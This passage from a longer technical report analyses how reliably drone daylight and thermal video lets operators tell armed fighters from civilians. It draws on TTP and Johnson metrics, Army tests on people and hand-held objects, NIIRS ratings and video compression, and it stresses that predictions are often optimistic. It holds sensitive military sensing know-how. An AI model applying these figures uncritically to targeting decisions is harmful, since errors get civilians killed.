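3. With a provisional V50 of 12 (only tests on people can supply the right value), V/V50 is 0.86 and E is 1.72.
4. The probability is about 44%.

Suppose haze halves the average to 1.5. V falls to 5.2 and the probability to about 20%, although the number of pixels across the person has not changed. Because of the square root, contrast has to fall to roughly a quarter of its original value to halve the average. In clear air, a camera with half as many pixels in each row and column would also give 20%, so this haze lowers the probability as much as losing three quarters of the pixels would.

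The answer depends heavily on the assumed average. An average of 2 gives 29%, and 4 gives 56%. Compression can also act as blur and lower the average further.

Johnson's averages gave this camera only a 13% chance of identification, compared with 44% under TTP. Both figures use the same detail in the feed, since the person spans 3.4 Johnson cycles and the TTP value of 10.3 is that count multiplied by 3. Part of the difference comes from the shape of the curve. The person reaches 54% of Johnson's identification threshold, where Johnson's curve gives 13%, but the TTP curve gives 27% at the same fraction of its threshold. Most of the rest comes from the threshold itself. TTP values tend to be about 2.7 times Johnson's, so a V50 of 12 corresponds to roughly 4.4 Johnson cycles, an easier task than one that needs 6.4. Because the two percentages describe tasks of different difficulty, the higher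 one is no reason to trust the feed more.

Neither TTP figure includes lucky guesses. Adding them for the armed-or-not question, as with Johnson's 13%, raises 44% to a score of about 72% and 20% to 60%. These scores may still be too high, because Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found that groups of trained observers got about one answer in ten wrong even on the clearest pictures. Image quality, training and apparent motivation did not explain the errors. Allowing for such mistakes lowers the scores to about 67% and 58%.

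### How well the predictions matched observers

To test the metric, the Army's researchers used thermal and visible-light pictures of twelve tracked military vehicles, each seen from twelve directions. They blurred the pictures in various ways, lowered the contrast or added noise, sometimes enough to hide the vehicle completely, then asked observers which vehicle each picture showed. An experiment typically had about 15 observers, all serving military personnel who had learned to identify the vehicles and scored at least 95% in a preliminary test.

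Vollmerhausen and Jacobs compared the observers' scores with the predictions, after correcting for guessing and for the one-in-ten mistakes. The TTP predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and 21 at worst, while Johnson's were off by about 10 on average and more than 30 at worst. In another experiment, sharpening blurred pictures raised correct identification by about 20 points. The TTP metric can predict this gain, but Johnson's cannot.

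These results are good evidence that the TTP metric ranks pictures of vehicles better than Johnson's does, but weaker evidence about people on a video feed. The metric's developers ran the tests themselves, the vehicles did not move, and the error figures come from a slightly earlier version of the probability curve. The visible-light pictures also needed a higher threshold than the thermal ones (28 compared with 20.8), and the researchers could find this only by testing observers.

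Other experiments examined sampling, the division of a continuous scene into pixels. Detail too fine for the pixel grid can show up as false patterns, an effect called aliasing. Fence posts, for example, can look fatter or thinner than they are, or vanish. The researchers simulated a thermal camera with 256 by 256 pixels and made the aliasing severe by shrinking the light-sensitive part of each pixel to a dot. The vehicles looked badly distorted, but the range at which observers could identify them fell by only 27%.

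Visible pixel edges did more harm than one might expect. When the researchers enlarged the picture elevenfold by repeating each pixel as a square block, the model's correction reduced the cycles on the target to 80% of their original number. With smooth interpolation, it reduced them to 96%. The observers' scores fitted these corrections well. If the same factors applied to the person in the example, the probability would be 35% with blocks and 42% with smooth interpolation. How the software fills in the enlarged picture therefore matters to operators who use digital zoom.

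Vollmerhausen and Jacobs warn that the sampling correction seems too optimistic for distant targets that span only a few pixels. A person who spans seven pixels is such a target, so the true figures may be lower.

### What else the object might be

Some of the largest errors in the validation work came from sharp pictures with very low contrast, on which observers did better than the model predicted. By chance, these pictures showed the vehicles from angles that made them easier to identify, so the errors did not reveal a fault in the metric. When the researchers repeated the test with heavy blur on the pictures that had previously had little, the pattern disappeared. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs conclude, "The target is not in the model". The metric describes the quality of the picture, and V50 has to account for everything that makes the task hard, including other objects that an observer might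 confuse with the target.

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs illustrate this with tanks from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had Soviet-designed T-72s. Egypt, which fought on the American side, owned both Soviet-designed T-62s and American M60s. A T-62 looks much like a T-72 and an M60 does not, so the distance at which a soldier could tell an Iraqi tank from an Egyptian one depended on which tanks Egypt had brought. Analysts often ask how far away a given sensor can identify a T-72. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs think nobody can answer until the analyst names the vehicles it must be told apart from.

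V50 depends on which vehicles the observer has to tell apart. When the researchers removed three vehicles that resembled others in the set of twelve, V50 for identification fell from 23.3 to 20.0. If adding a few look-alikes raised the V50 in the shared example by the same proportion, from 12 to 14, the probability of identification would fall from 44% to 37% with no change in the feed.

The same applies to the question "is this person holding a rifle?" Telling a rifle from empty hands is easier than telling it from a spade, a length of pipe or a folded tripod. A test that compares people holding rifles only with empty-handed people will therefore set the feed limit too high for a farming district. Nomination software may make the comparison harder still, because an object usually reaches the operator only if it looked enough like a target for the software to mark it, so many of the harmless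 objects in the boxes will be close look-alikes.

The model also predicts an average over a group of observers and a group of targets, not the chance of identifying a particular object. In an invented example, observers are right 95% of the time when the alternative is empty hands and 55% when it is a spade. A test with equal numbers of both would give an average of 75%, which matches neither case and hides the fact that operators facing spades are close to guessing. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs make the same point about tests that mix tanks, trucks and armoured personnel carriers. They advise modelling the easy and hard comparisons separately, because trucks are much easier to pick out than the other two are to tell apart.

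### Measuring a real camera with triangles

To use the TTP metric, an engineer has to know the blur and noise added by each part of the camera, but a buyer may prefer to measure the finished product. The traditional test for thermal cameras uses four heated bars. Ratches and colleagues describe how a tester lowers the temperature difference between the bars and their surroundings until an observer can no longer distinguish the bars, then raises it until they are just visible again.

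Piet Bijl and Mathieu Valeton of the Dutch research institute TNO proposed an alternative to the bar-pattern test in *Triangle orientation discrimination* (1998). They objected that bar patterns are unsuitable for cameras with a pixel grid and that the test doesn't account for where the bars fall on the grid. The result also depends on how sure observers want to be before they say they see the bars, so a camera can score worse with a cautious observer than with a bold one. In the Dutch test, the observer sees a triangle pointing in one of four directions and has to name the direction, guessing if necessary, so each answer can be marked right or wrong.

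Adomeit (2020), in *Assessment of Thermal Imagers according to the Triangle Orientation Discrimination (TOD) Method*, sets out how the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB runs it:

1. The triangle sits on a turntable in front of a plate with an adjustable temperature, and an optical system projects it into the camera.
2. A shutter closes, the turntable picks a direction at random, and the shutter opens. The triangle also shifts slightly relative to the pixels each time.
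3. The observer answers twelve times at each temperature difference, usually for six to ten differences between two easily visible extremes.
4. The tester fits a curve to the answers and reads off the temperature difference at which 75% are correct.
5. The tester repeats the process with smaller triangles until observers score below 80% even at high contrast.

The resulting curve shows how much contrast the camera needs for each size of triangle. *Guidelines for accurate TOD measurement* (Bijl and Valeton, 1999) adds a statistical check for rejecting unreliable thresholds. In a direct comparison on the twelve-vehicle set, the triangle test and the Army's approach agreed well overall when the vehicle's characteristic size was 6.3 times the size of the smallest triangle that observers could judge.

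The triangle test measures the performance of a camera and its display, which the TTP metric predicts from their design. Neither gives the threshold for telling a rifle from a spade. The laboratory version of the test also leaves out the effects of the atmosphere and the data link. *Evaluation of triangle orientation discrimination for field testing of imager performance* (2018) used simulated images of triangles at various distances to examine the idea of running the test outdoors. A drone team could set up triangular panels and view them from 4,000 m through the actual link, which would include the effects of that day's haze, although motionless triangles are easier for a video encoder to compress than a walking person.

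### Rating pictures by the tasks they support

Image analysts instead rate a picture by the tasks they could do with it, using the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which runs from 0 to 9. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*, an analyst with a level 1 picture can distinguish runways from taxiways at a large airfield, while a level 0 picture is useless.

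IEEE's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* (2022) matches the levels to ground resolved distance, roughly the smallest gap at which two objects still look separate. Level 8 covers 10 to 20 cm, level 7 covers 20 to 40 cm and level 6 covers 40 to 75 cm. Showing a gap takes at least two pixels, so the example's daylight camera, with pixels 11 cm wide, has a resolved distance of 22 cm at best. Its picture therefore reaches level 7, not the level 8 that pixel width alone would suggest. The thermal camera, with a resolved distance of 44 cm, reaches level 6.

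Video has its own version with levels from 3 to 11. Each criterion combines a task, an object, an activity and a setting. Chen, Chen and Blasch (2021), in *On the Development of a Classification Based Automated Motion Imagery Interpretability Prediction*, quote one at level 5, which involves tracking a car or light truck as it drives independently in medium traffic. They also reproduce an equation that estimates the video level from measurements:

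level = 14 − log₂(GSD) − log₂(1/RER) − exp(0.5 × (26 − PSNR)) − other losses

GSD, the ground sample distance, is the width of ground each pixel covers, and RER, the relative edge response, measures how sharply the picture shows an edge. Doubling the GSD lowers the rating by one level, and so does halving the sharpness of edges. Noise, measured by PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, has a much more sudden effect. It lowers the rating by about a seventh of a level at 30 decibels, a whole level at 26 and more than seven levels at 22. The other losses come from camera motion, poor contrast, moving objects and artefacts.

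Chen and colleagues caution that such engineering measurements do not always agree with analysts' ratings. They trained a neural network on 66 aerial video clips that analysts had rated, then tested it on ten more. Its best configuration had an average error of 0.41 to 0.51 levels over three training runs. By the equation, half a level equals a 40% change in pixel width, which is a large error for an operator near the feed limit.

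A NIIRS level is useful for requesting video or quickly rejecting a poor feed. But it describes which tasks analysts can do, not how often they get them right, and it rates the whole clip rather than the one object the operator has to judge.

### Models in use in 2025–26

The US Army currently makes these predictions with software called the Night Vision Integrated Performance Model, which uses the TTP metric, and no newer standard appears to have replaced it by 2026. Fraunhofer was still running the triangle test in 2020. The video scale is a standard of the Motion Imagery Standards Board, which had revised it again by the time Chen and colleagues wrote. Johnson's criteria are also still used, mostly in the detection, recognition and identification ranges that camera manufacturers advertise.

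Because several systems are in use, it is easy to compare a value from one with a threshold from another. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs convert the Army's standard Johnson threshold of 6 for identifying vehicles to a V50 of 19.9. They assume the threshold came from a test with six choices, and multiply it by 1.23 to remove the effect of guessing and by 2.7 to change metrics. In the shared example, V is 10.3, which gives a 25% probability of identification with the converted threshold. An engineer who compared the same 10.3 with the unconverted threshold of 6 would report 74%.

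## Thresholds for telling fighters from civilians in daylight and infrared

The converted threshold of 19.9 is for vehicles. Predicting what an operator can tell about a person requires a threshold from tests on people, and the US Army first had to define what identifying a person means. In *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables For Human Targets, Urban Operations*, Self, Miller and Dixon (2005) rewrote the Army's definitions to cover people in cities, including what they wear and carry.

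| Level | What the observer can tell about a person |
|---|---|
| Classification | That it is a human and not some other animal |
| Recognition | That the person wears headgear or load-bearing equipment, or carries something long in two hands or something small in one |
| Identification | A rifle from a rake or shovel, a handgun from a grenade or phone, an armoured helmet from a construction helmet or turban |
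| Feature identification | An M16 from an AK-47, a French uniform from a Chinese one, one face in a crowd |

Identification in this sense means seeing that someone is armed or potentially a combatant, which is close to what the confirming operator has to decide. But Self and colleagues add that deciding between combatant and non-combatant "does not fit into the simple hierarchical structure". The observer has to weigh several observations together with information from outside the picture. The Army's definitions of about 1992 assumed that identifying a vehicle's model also established which side it was on. Under the 2005 definitions, no level confirms which side a vehicle or person is on.

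### How a thermal picture forms and what it loses

Every object gives off infrared radiation, and gives off more as it warms up. A thermal camera's lens focuses this radiation on an array of detectors, and the electronics turn differences in its intensity into shades of grey. In an uncooled detector, each pixel is a tiny plate whose electrical resistance changes as the radiation warms it slightly. A cooled detector, which a small refrigerator keeps very cold, responds to the radiation directly. It picks up smaller differences but weighs and costs more.

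The radiation also depends on emissivity, which is how efficiently a surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. Skin and cloth radiate efficiently, but bare metal radiates poorly and mostly reflects its surroundings, so a steel tool under a clear sky can look colder than it is. A range guide from the camera maker Leonardo DRS lists emissivity, size, temperature and motion among the properties of a target that affect how far away a thermal camera will show it.

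The ΔT in the Army's clutter formula measures how strongly a person stands out:

ΔT = √((average temperature of the person − average temperature of the background)² + (spread of temperatures within the person)²)

The spread is a standard deviation. If the sun has warmed the ground to the average temperature of a person's clothes and skin, the first term is zero. With a spread of 1 °C, ΔT is then also 1 °C, and the outline largely disappears, although the face may remain as a bright spot and a cool jacket as a dark patch. On a hotter afternoon the ground can be warmer than the person, who then appears dark against it. The ground may match the person again as it cools in the evening.

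Thermal video does not show the colour of clothing, because most dyes hardly change how cloth radiates at these wavelengths. Printed emblems also disappear, because ink and cloth have the same temperature and nearly the same emissivity. In at least one investigated strike, the operators did not see the emblems on aid vehicles at night. Faces appear as warm and cool patches, without the colour of skin, eyes or hair. At 4,000 m, the whole head covers about one pixel in the example thermal camera's image.

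Diffraction also blurs long wavelengths more. A lens can pass stripes only up to a limit, in cycles per radian, equal to its width divided by the wavelength. The thermal pixels in the example could record 9.2 cycles per milliradian. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres, a lens must be more than 9 cm wide to pass any contrast in stripes that fine, and considerably wider to pass much. At 4 micrometres, a mid-wave camera needs a lens just under 4 cm wide to pass any. Large drones can carry wide lenses, but a small drone with a long-wave camera may never deliver the detail its pixel count suggests.

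### Nine kinds of person

*New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments* (Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues, 2010) reports the experiment closest to the operator's task and is the source of the provisional V50 of 12 for the daylight camera. Most of the researchers worked at the Army's night-vision laboratory at Fort Belvoir, which had developed the TTP metric. The Office of Naval Research and the Marine Corps had asked for the study, and the Marine Corps chose three categories of people, each with three types.

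| Category | Type | Clothing | Carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly force | US soldier | Army uniform, body armour, ammunition pouches | M4 rifle or AT-4 rocket launcher |
| Friendly force | US Marine | Woodland or desert uniform | M16 rifle or AT-4 |
| Friendly force | Eastern European or Asian soldier | Woodland or Soviet uniform | AK-47 or rocket-propelled grenade launcher |
| Combatant | Urban insurgent | Mixed military and civilian clothes | AK-47 or grenade launcher |
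| Combatant | Rural insurgent | Local clothing with an ammunition belt and head wrap, or with a military jacket | AK-47 or grenade launcher |
| Combatant | Hostile militia | All black, with or without body armour | AK-47 or grenade launcher |
| Non-combatant | Local inhabitant | Local clothing with a head-dress | Broom or walking stick |
| Non-combatant | Contract labourer | Cargo trousers and hard hat, with or without a jacket | Shovel or stack of pipes |
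| Non-combatant | Reporter | Western clothing, with or without body armour | Microphone boom or shoulder camera |

Seven men of average build took turns playing the types, so that observers could not associate a role with one man's body or walk. Each man walked around a square, about two paces to a side, in a large grassy field in Maryland in late July. Cameras set close together recorded him from a single distance, by day and by night. The videos lasted about ten seconds, long enough to show his front, back and both sides. To vary how much detail the observers saw, the researchers applied six to eleven levels of blur to the videos, depending on the band.

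Most of the observers were serving military personnel. The observers had a briefing on how the nine types looked through the cameras, then practised on videos of an actor who did not appear in the experiment. They learned immediately whether each practice answer was right, and had to score at least 95% to continue. In the experiment, each video played once and faded to black, and observers then had unlimited time to choose one of the nine types. Another version used still pictures from the front or the left side, which stayed on the screen until the observer answered.

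Boettcher and colleagues corrected the scores for guessing and mistakes, as in the vehicle tests, then fitted the TTP curve to them to find the V50 for each band. The values in brackets use a second way of calculating contrast.

| Band | Moving, day | Moving, night | Still, day | Still, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight (black and white) | 12 (10) | – | – | – |
| Image intensifier | – | 11 | – | – |
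| Short-wave infrared | 11 | 13 | 52 (50) | 50 (46) |
| Mid-wave infrared | 17 (15) | 23 (16) | – | – |
| Long-wave infrared | 16 | 24 (18) | 63 | 56 (42) |

By these figures, observers needed more detail in a thermal image than in one made with reflected light. The thermal cameras recorded the shape of the hard hat or rifle but lost most of the pattern and tone of the clothing.

### How far to trust the thresholds

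The researchers doubted some of their own values, mainly because of how they had to calculate contrast. They had adjusted each band's brightness and contrast to show the people and weapons as clearly as possible, which made the background in the mid-wave pictures nearly black. The Army's formula divides by the summed brightness of person and background, so it gives a contrast of at least 1 when the background is completely black, however faint the person is. Several of the thermal pictures fell outside the range the model was designed for.

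The second formula limits these extreme values. It reduces the contrast of the long-wave pictures at night from 0.57 to 0.34, and V50 from 24 to 18. The observers and their answers were the same, so the lower V50 doesn't mean that the task became easier. The TTP value grows roughly with the square root of contrast, and 24 × √(0.34/0.57) is 18.5, which accounts for nearly the whole change. An engineer can use either threshold but must calculate the feed's contrast with the matching formula.

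The difference between day and night is doubtful by the same arithmetic. By day the long-wave pictures had a contrast of 0.26 under the first formula. Multiplying the daytime V50 of 16 by √(0.57/0.26) gives 23.7, almost exactly the night-time value of 24. Observers therefore seem to have done about equally well at the same level of blur, while the formula counted extra contrast in the night pictures that didn't help them. In a preliminary check that supports this, Boettcher and colleagues reduced the contrast of the long-wave night pictures to 0.30, and the observers' performance did not change.

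The thresholds may also be less reliable for distant people. The Army's model assumed that the picture fills about 15° of the observer's view, but a distant person on a screen fills far less, and the eye's sensitivity to contrast depends on how large the details appear. Boettcher and colleagues say it is unclear how well the thresholds will predict performance in other environments, and they planned to check the thresholds against field data.

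### Why moving pictures needed less detail

With the long-wave camera, the daytime threshold for a still was about four times the threshold for a video, and the night threshold was a little more than twice as high. With the short-wave camera, the threshold for a still was about four to five times as high. According to the model, an observer who can just identify a walking person at 1,200 m in daytime video from the long-wave camera would have to come within about 300 m to do as well from a still.

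Part of the advantage probably comes from movement. A man carrying a stack of pipes moves differently from one carrying a rifle at the ready, and an object that is a smudge in one frame can become recognisable as it swings past the body. *Automatic Target Cueing (ATC)*, Se's 2013 survey for the Canadian defence research agency, describes a later series of US Army experiments in which observers identified human activities and two-handed objects. Teaney and colleagues, who reported the experiments in 2012, found that movement heavily influenced whether an observer could identify an action.

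But the nine-person videos also showed every side of the man, while each still showed only one. A rifle hidden from behind becomes obvious when he turns. The experiment did not separate the effect of motion from that of seeing more sides, so it cannot show how well observers would do with a video of someone walking away from the camera, or with several stills from different sides. Unlimited viewing time did not make up for the information missing from the stills.

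The values for stills may also be less reliable. Se reports that Deaver and colleagues compared the Johnson and TTP metrics on human activities in 2009 and found that TTP worked better for moving scenes and Johnson's for static ones. A V50 of 56 or 63 is still useful evidence that stills are much harder, but it is a weaker basis for precise predictions.

If the software sends the operator a single cropped frame, the operator has the still-picture task, even when the drone is recording video. The person in the shared example is standing beside a track, which puts the operator somewhere between the two cases. It would help if the person shifted their weight or turned around, and circling them with the drone might help too, but camera movement can also make identification harder. In *Target acquisition performance*, Beintema, Bijl and colleagues (2008) showed observers thermal pictures of military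 and civilian objects held in two hands. Unlike in earlier studies, camera movement did not improve performance, probably because the movement was faster and smeared the picture.

### The thermal camera at 4,000 m

The example's thermal camera has a TTP value of 27.5, based on 9.2 cycles per milliradian and the same average of 3 assumed for the daylight camera's square-root term. This gives a V of 5.2. The table also shows the score that each probability would produce on the nine-way test, where random guessing scores 11%.

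| Picture | V50 | Probability | Correct answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, moving | 12 | 44% | 46 |
| Long-wave, moving, day | 16 | 14% | 22 |
| Long-wave, moving, night | 24 | 8% | 18 |
| Long-wave, still, day | 63 | 2% | 13 |
| Long-wave, still, night | 56 | 3% | 13 |

With a still image, the operator would do barely better than by guessing. Even if the person were moving, the thermal camera would have to be within about 1,300 m by day, or 860 m at night, to reach a 50% probability.

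The fall from 14% to 8% at night is probably exaggerated, because the calculation keeps the average at 3 while using a threshold for high-contrast pictures. If the average rose in proportion to the square root of the night-time contrast, to about 4.4, the probability would return to 14%. The daytime figure is also rough, since an average of 2 would lower it to 8% and an average of 4 would raise it to 20%. With any of these values, the thermal camera still falls well short of the daylight camera.

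Most of the gap between the two cameras comes from the difference in pixel count. With the daylight camera's pixel count and the same average, the thermal camera would reach 32% by day and 20% at night. Thermal cameras on small drones typically have 640 by 512 pixels, and some of the lightest have 320 by 256 or fewer. Large drones often use 640 by 512 too, with longer lenses, while some newer cameras have 1280 by 1024. A 320 by 256 camera with the example's 2.0° field of view would reach only 6% by day and 3% at night.

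Manufacturers' detection ranges can make this weakness easy to miss. *Target Recognition and Classification*, a guide from the thermal camera maker FLIR, defines detection as seeing a hot spot on the monitor, even if it is a single pixel. The person in the example spans more than three thermal pixels and easily meets that definition.

### From nine types to fighter or civilian

Scores on the nine-person test show how often observers named the exact type of person. Mistaking an American soldier for a Marine counted the same as mistaking a labourer for an insurgent. The published results don't show which types observers confused, so we can't calculate from them how often observers chose the right category.

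An observer who names the right type 46 times in 100, as predicted for the daylight camera, could get the category right anywhere from 46 to 100 times, depending on how many of the mistakes cross into another category. Spreading the mistakes evenly over the other eight types gives about 59. For the thermal camera at night, the even spread gives 38, compared with 33 for blind guessing among three categories. Real mistakes would not spread evenly. A man in local clothing with a walking stick looks more like a rural insurgent with a rifle than like a reporter, and mistaking him for the insurgent is the kind of error that gets civilians killed.

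The test also tied status to what each person carried. Every combatant had an AK-47 or a grenade launcher, and every non-combatant had a tool or camera equipment. An observer who could identify the object could therefore tell whether the person was a civilian, and only had to separate friend from enemy. Where farmers commonly own rifles and fighters commonly leave their weapons at home, an operator could identify every object correctly and still often be wrong about who was a fighter.

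Other conditions also helped the observers. They saw one person at a time, in an open field, with the object held at the ready or on the shoulder. They had just studied the same costumes in the same pictures, and they knew that each person belonged to one of nine types. All the actors were adult men, so the observers never had to tell children from adults. The paper does not give the height of the cameras, but it describes front, back and side views, which suggests that the cameras were near the ground. From a drone, a hat brim or shoulders can hide much of what those observers could see.

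For an operator watching a village street from above, the 44% is more likely to be too high than too low, because most differences between the test and the operator's task favour the observers in the field in Maryland. Some conditions did make the test harder. The observers had to choose among nine answers instead of two, and the daylight camera recorded only in black and white. A colour camera might show a high-visibility vest or the markings on a uniform with fewer pixels.

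### Objects held in the hands

The nine-person thresholds are based on the size of the whole body, so they can't show how much detail an observer needs to identify the weapon. An observer might recognise the labourer by his hard hat without making out the shovel. Tests on hand-held objects remove clues like the hat.

Adomeit (2012), in *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, used a thermal camera to film a person in two infrared bands, at four distances, holding each of 13 objects in front of the chest. Seventeen observers then tried to name each object, with no time limit. From the results, Adomeit proposed a standard hand-held target with a size of 0.24 m and a temperature difference of 1 °C. The thresholds are in line pairs, as in Johnson's method. The table shows the width in pixels that each threshold requires, at two pixels per line pair, and the distance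 at which the example's thermal camera would provide it.

| Task | Line pairs | Pixel width needed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: is the person carrying anything? | 2.5 | 4.8 cm | 880 m |
| Recognition: a long-, medium- or short-range weapon, or civilian equipment? | 3.5 | 3.4 cm | 630 m |
| Identification: which object, such as an AK-47, an axe or a shovel? | 5 | 2.4 cm | 440 m |

The last pixel width is close to the 2.5 cm that the rough one-cycle rule gave for making out the thickness of a rifle. At 4,000 m, the thermal camera puts 0.55 line pairs across the 0.24 m target. Johnson's curve gives about a 1% chance of seeing that the person is carrying anything, though the curve is unreliable this far below the threshold. An operator looking for a weapon therefore has a much worse chance than the 14% from the nine-person test, in which clothing, gait and views from every side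 helped.

Adomeit calls the values preliminary and says the test needs repeating with other viewing angles, other ways of carrying the object, and movement. Viewing angle is likely to matter a great deal. Beintema and colleagues found that the direction in which a two-handed object pointed strongly affected performance, as one would expect, since a rifle aimed at the camera shows little more than its muzzle. Two models, one based on the triangle test and the other on the Army's TTP metric, predicted this effect well, and their predicted identification distances were close to those observers achieved. This suggests that the models could be used for weapons and tools, provided the threshold comes from tests on such objects.

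Beintema and colleagues also tried to recover detail with software. Combining several frames into one sharper image helped less than the models had predicted, again probably because of the smear. Automatic contrast adjustment worked about as well as careful manual adjustment, which is useful when an operator has no time to adjust the contrast by hand.

Objects small enough to hold in one hand are even harder to identify. Moyer, Hixson and colleagues (2006), in *Probability of identification of small hand-held objects for electro-optic forward-looking infrared systems*, measured thresholds for twelve such objects, from harmless to potentially lethal, viewed from twelve angles in visible light and both thermal bands. They found the thresholds by blurring the pictures, then checked whether these predicted observers' scores when the pictures were blurred and also had fewer pixels, as they would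 at a distance. In a related experiment, *Handheld threat object identification performance of 2D visible imagery versus 3D*, Krapels, Driggers and colleagues (2005) also used twelve objects, pairing weapons with things that people might mistake for them. The objects included a hand grenade and a mobile phone. A phone about 15 cm long would span one or two of the example's daylight pixels and less than one thermal pixel, so no operator could tell it from a grenade by its shape in either picture.

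### Daylight against the infrared bands

A German experiment on handheld objects doesn't support the pattern in the nine-person thresholds, where short-wave infrared cameras seemed about as good as daylight ones and clearly better than thermal ones. For *SWIR, VIS and LWIR observer performance against handheld objects* (2016), Fraunhofer researchers filmed a person holding each of nine civilian and military objects from five distances. They used colour, short-wave and long-wave (thermal) cameras with similar resolution, and filmed by day so that poor light would not decide the result. Fifteen observers did best with the colour camera, then the short-wave, then the long-wave, but only the colour camera's lead was statistically significant.

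Contrast may explain part of the disagreement. The short-wave pictures in the nine-person test had the lowest contrast, 0.17 by day. Low contrast lowers V50, just as high contrast raised it for the thermal pictures at night. Dividing each daytime threshold for moving people by the square root of the contrast gives about 18 for daylight, 27 for short-wave and 31 for long-wave. On that measure, short-wave is nearer to long-wave than to daylight, as in the German test. The comparison is crude because the cameras and the size of the displayed pictures differed. Colour could also have helped the German observers, since the American daylight camera did not record colour.

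The German researchers could not explain their results with the usual measures of contrast. They suggest that once contrast is high enough, the shape of the object matters more. This fits the American finding that observers did no worse with lower-contrast versions of the thermal night pictures. If shape does matter more, turning up the contrast on a clear but coarse thermal feed will help the operator little, and the operator needs more pixels on the object.

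### Newer thresholds for people

The 2010 values were an early step. Se reports that in 2012 Teaney and colleagues used the Army's accumulated experiments to define a standard set of thresholds for recognising and identifying people, their activities and the objects they hold. *Current target acquisition methodology in force on force simulations* (Hixson, Miller and Mazz, 2017) describes further new criteria for people and urban settings, which the Army uses in simulated battles as well as in designing cameras. No public calibration from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced them.

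Cameras alone don't settle which side a figure is on, but the Army's simulations model that judgement. *Representation of Search and Target Acquisition Protocol in Models and Simulation* (Lovell, Gabrovic and colleagues, 2019) examines Infantry Warrior Simulation, a program that models individual soldiers. After detecting a figure, a simulated soldier can reach a level called "force call" and then one called "correct force". Their names suggest that the first means deciding which side the figure is on and the second means getting it right. In a test with one soldier from each side, 300 m apart, the probabilities were 91% for detection, 70% for force call and 54% for correct force. All three used the same picture, and the threshold for correct force was 2.6 times that for detection.

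The program then draws random numbers to decide which level the simulated soldier reaches. Lovell and colleagues object that real soldiers build up knowledge as they watch, for example by noticing hostile behaviour, and recommend that the program store what the simulated soldier has already learned. Their test scenario had no civilians in it, so even the 54% does not account for the possibility that the person at 300 m is a civilian.

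## What video compression and lost data remove

The pixel counts and probabilities so far are based on the assumption that the detail the camera records reaches the screen. In the shared example, the video has to fit through a 3 Mbit/s link. An encoder, a chip or program that compresses video, makes it fit by discarding information. The decoder at the other end rebuilds a picture that still measures 1280 by 720 pixels but may show much less detail than that size suggests.

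### How an encoder saves data

The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems names two compression standards as the most common on surveillance platforms: JPEG 2000, which treats each frame as a separate still picture, and H.264, which also uses the similarity between frames. H.264 dates from 2003 and works roughly like this:

1. The encoder separates brightness from colour and keeps the colour at half the resolution in each direction. This alone cuts 24 bits per pixel to 12.
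2. It divides the frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. For each block it searches an earlier frame for a similar patch, and sends the distance and direction of the shift instead of the patch itself.
3. It subtracts this prediction from the real block and describes what remains as a sum of patterns, from an even grey through broad stripes to fine ones.
4. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, so weak patterns become zero.
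5. It packs the numbers into short codes, with no further loss.

The encoder occasionally sends a complete frame, which the decoder can rebuild without any earlier frame. When the scene produces too much data for the link's bit rate, the encoder increases the quantization step size.

Most of the damage to faint objects comes from rounding. Suppose four neighbouring pixels showed bare ground in the last frame, each with a brightness of 100, and a rifle now darkens one of them to 94. The differences are 0, 0, −6 and 0. The encoder represents them as a combination of four patterns, with strengths of about 3, 1.6, 3 and 3.9, ignoring signs. It then rounds each strength to the nearest multiple of a step size. If the step size is 10, all four round to zero, and the decoder keeps showing bare ground. If the rifle had darkened the pixel by 60 instead of 6, the strengths would be ten times as large,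 and the decoded picture would show the rifle almost unchanged.

Compression can remove more detail when people and objects are small in the picture. In the daylight feed, a person 1.75 m tall is 16 pixels high and covers about 47 pixels, so the whole body can fit into a single block. A rifle 90 cm long and 5 cm thick covers the area of about four pixels. Encoders typically weigh the bits each choice uses against the error it leaves in the picture. A faint error across four pixels adds almost nothing to the combined total, so marking the block as unchanged often gives the lowest total.

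Movement increases the amount of data needed to encode the video. A block that contains a walking person also contains ground that stays still, so no single shift predicts the whole block well. The encoder can split the block into smaller pieces, but each piece needs its own data. When the camera turns or zooms, nearly every block in the frame changes. The encoder then increases the quantization step size everywhere, including on the person.

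### Bits per pixel

The daylight camera produces 27.6 million pixels a second (1280 × 720 pixels at 30 frames a second). At 3 million bits a second, the compressed video has 0.11 bits per pixel, down from 12 after the colour resolution is reduced, a compression of about 110:1. Each frame averages 100,000 bits for its 3,600 blocks, or 28 bits per block, which is about as much data as three or four letters of plain text.

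The number of bits per pixel can differ greatly from the average. If the camera holds still, blocks of unchanging ground take almost no bits, which leaves more for the person. The thermal camera has fewer pixels to send, so at 30 frames a second the same link would give it 0.31 bits per pixel. If the two cameras shared the link equally, the daylight feed would drop to 0.05 bits per pixel and the thermal feed to 0.15.

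Video labelled "1280 by 720" keeps that label however much detail the encoder removes. Suppose the encoder describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 patterns, and rounding removes all but the coarsest 16. The remaining detail is what a camera with half as many pixels in each row and column could have recorded. By the earlier TTP calculation, the probability of naming the type of person would fall from 44% to 20%. Colour detail is lost even when the rounding is gentle. A red cross one pixel wide on an armband shares its colour value with three neighbouring pixels, so the red may fade into the sleeve.

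An undated H.264 videoconferencing test from Jisc, which runs Britain's network for universities and colleges, gives a rough idea of how much detail compression removes. Text 2.3% as high as the screen was illegible at 384 and 768 kbit/s but legible at 2 Mbit/s. The person in the daylight feed takes up about 2.2% of the screen's height. Printed text doesn't move, and it has far more contrast than most things people carry.

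### Bit rates of real links

Few bit rates for military video links are public. The best documented come from a US Army drone programme of around 1980, described in *Video Bandwidth Reduction/Compression Research for the Army Remotely Piloted Vehicle System* (Agin, Hershberger and Lukosevicius, 1980). The drone's compression unit could send 3.02, 1.60, 0.80, 0.40 or 0.20 Mbit/s. The lower rates were meant to make the signal harder to jam by reducing its bandwidth. At its top rate, the unit carried 256 by 262 pixels at 7.5 frames a second. The link in the shared example has almost the same capacity but carries 55 times as many pixels.

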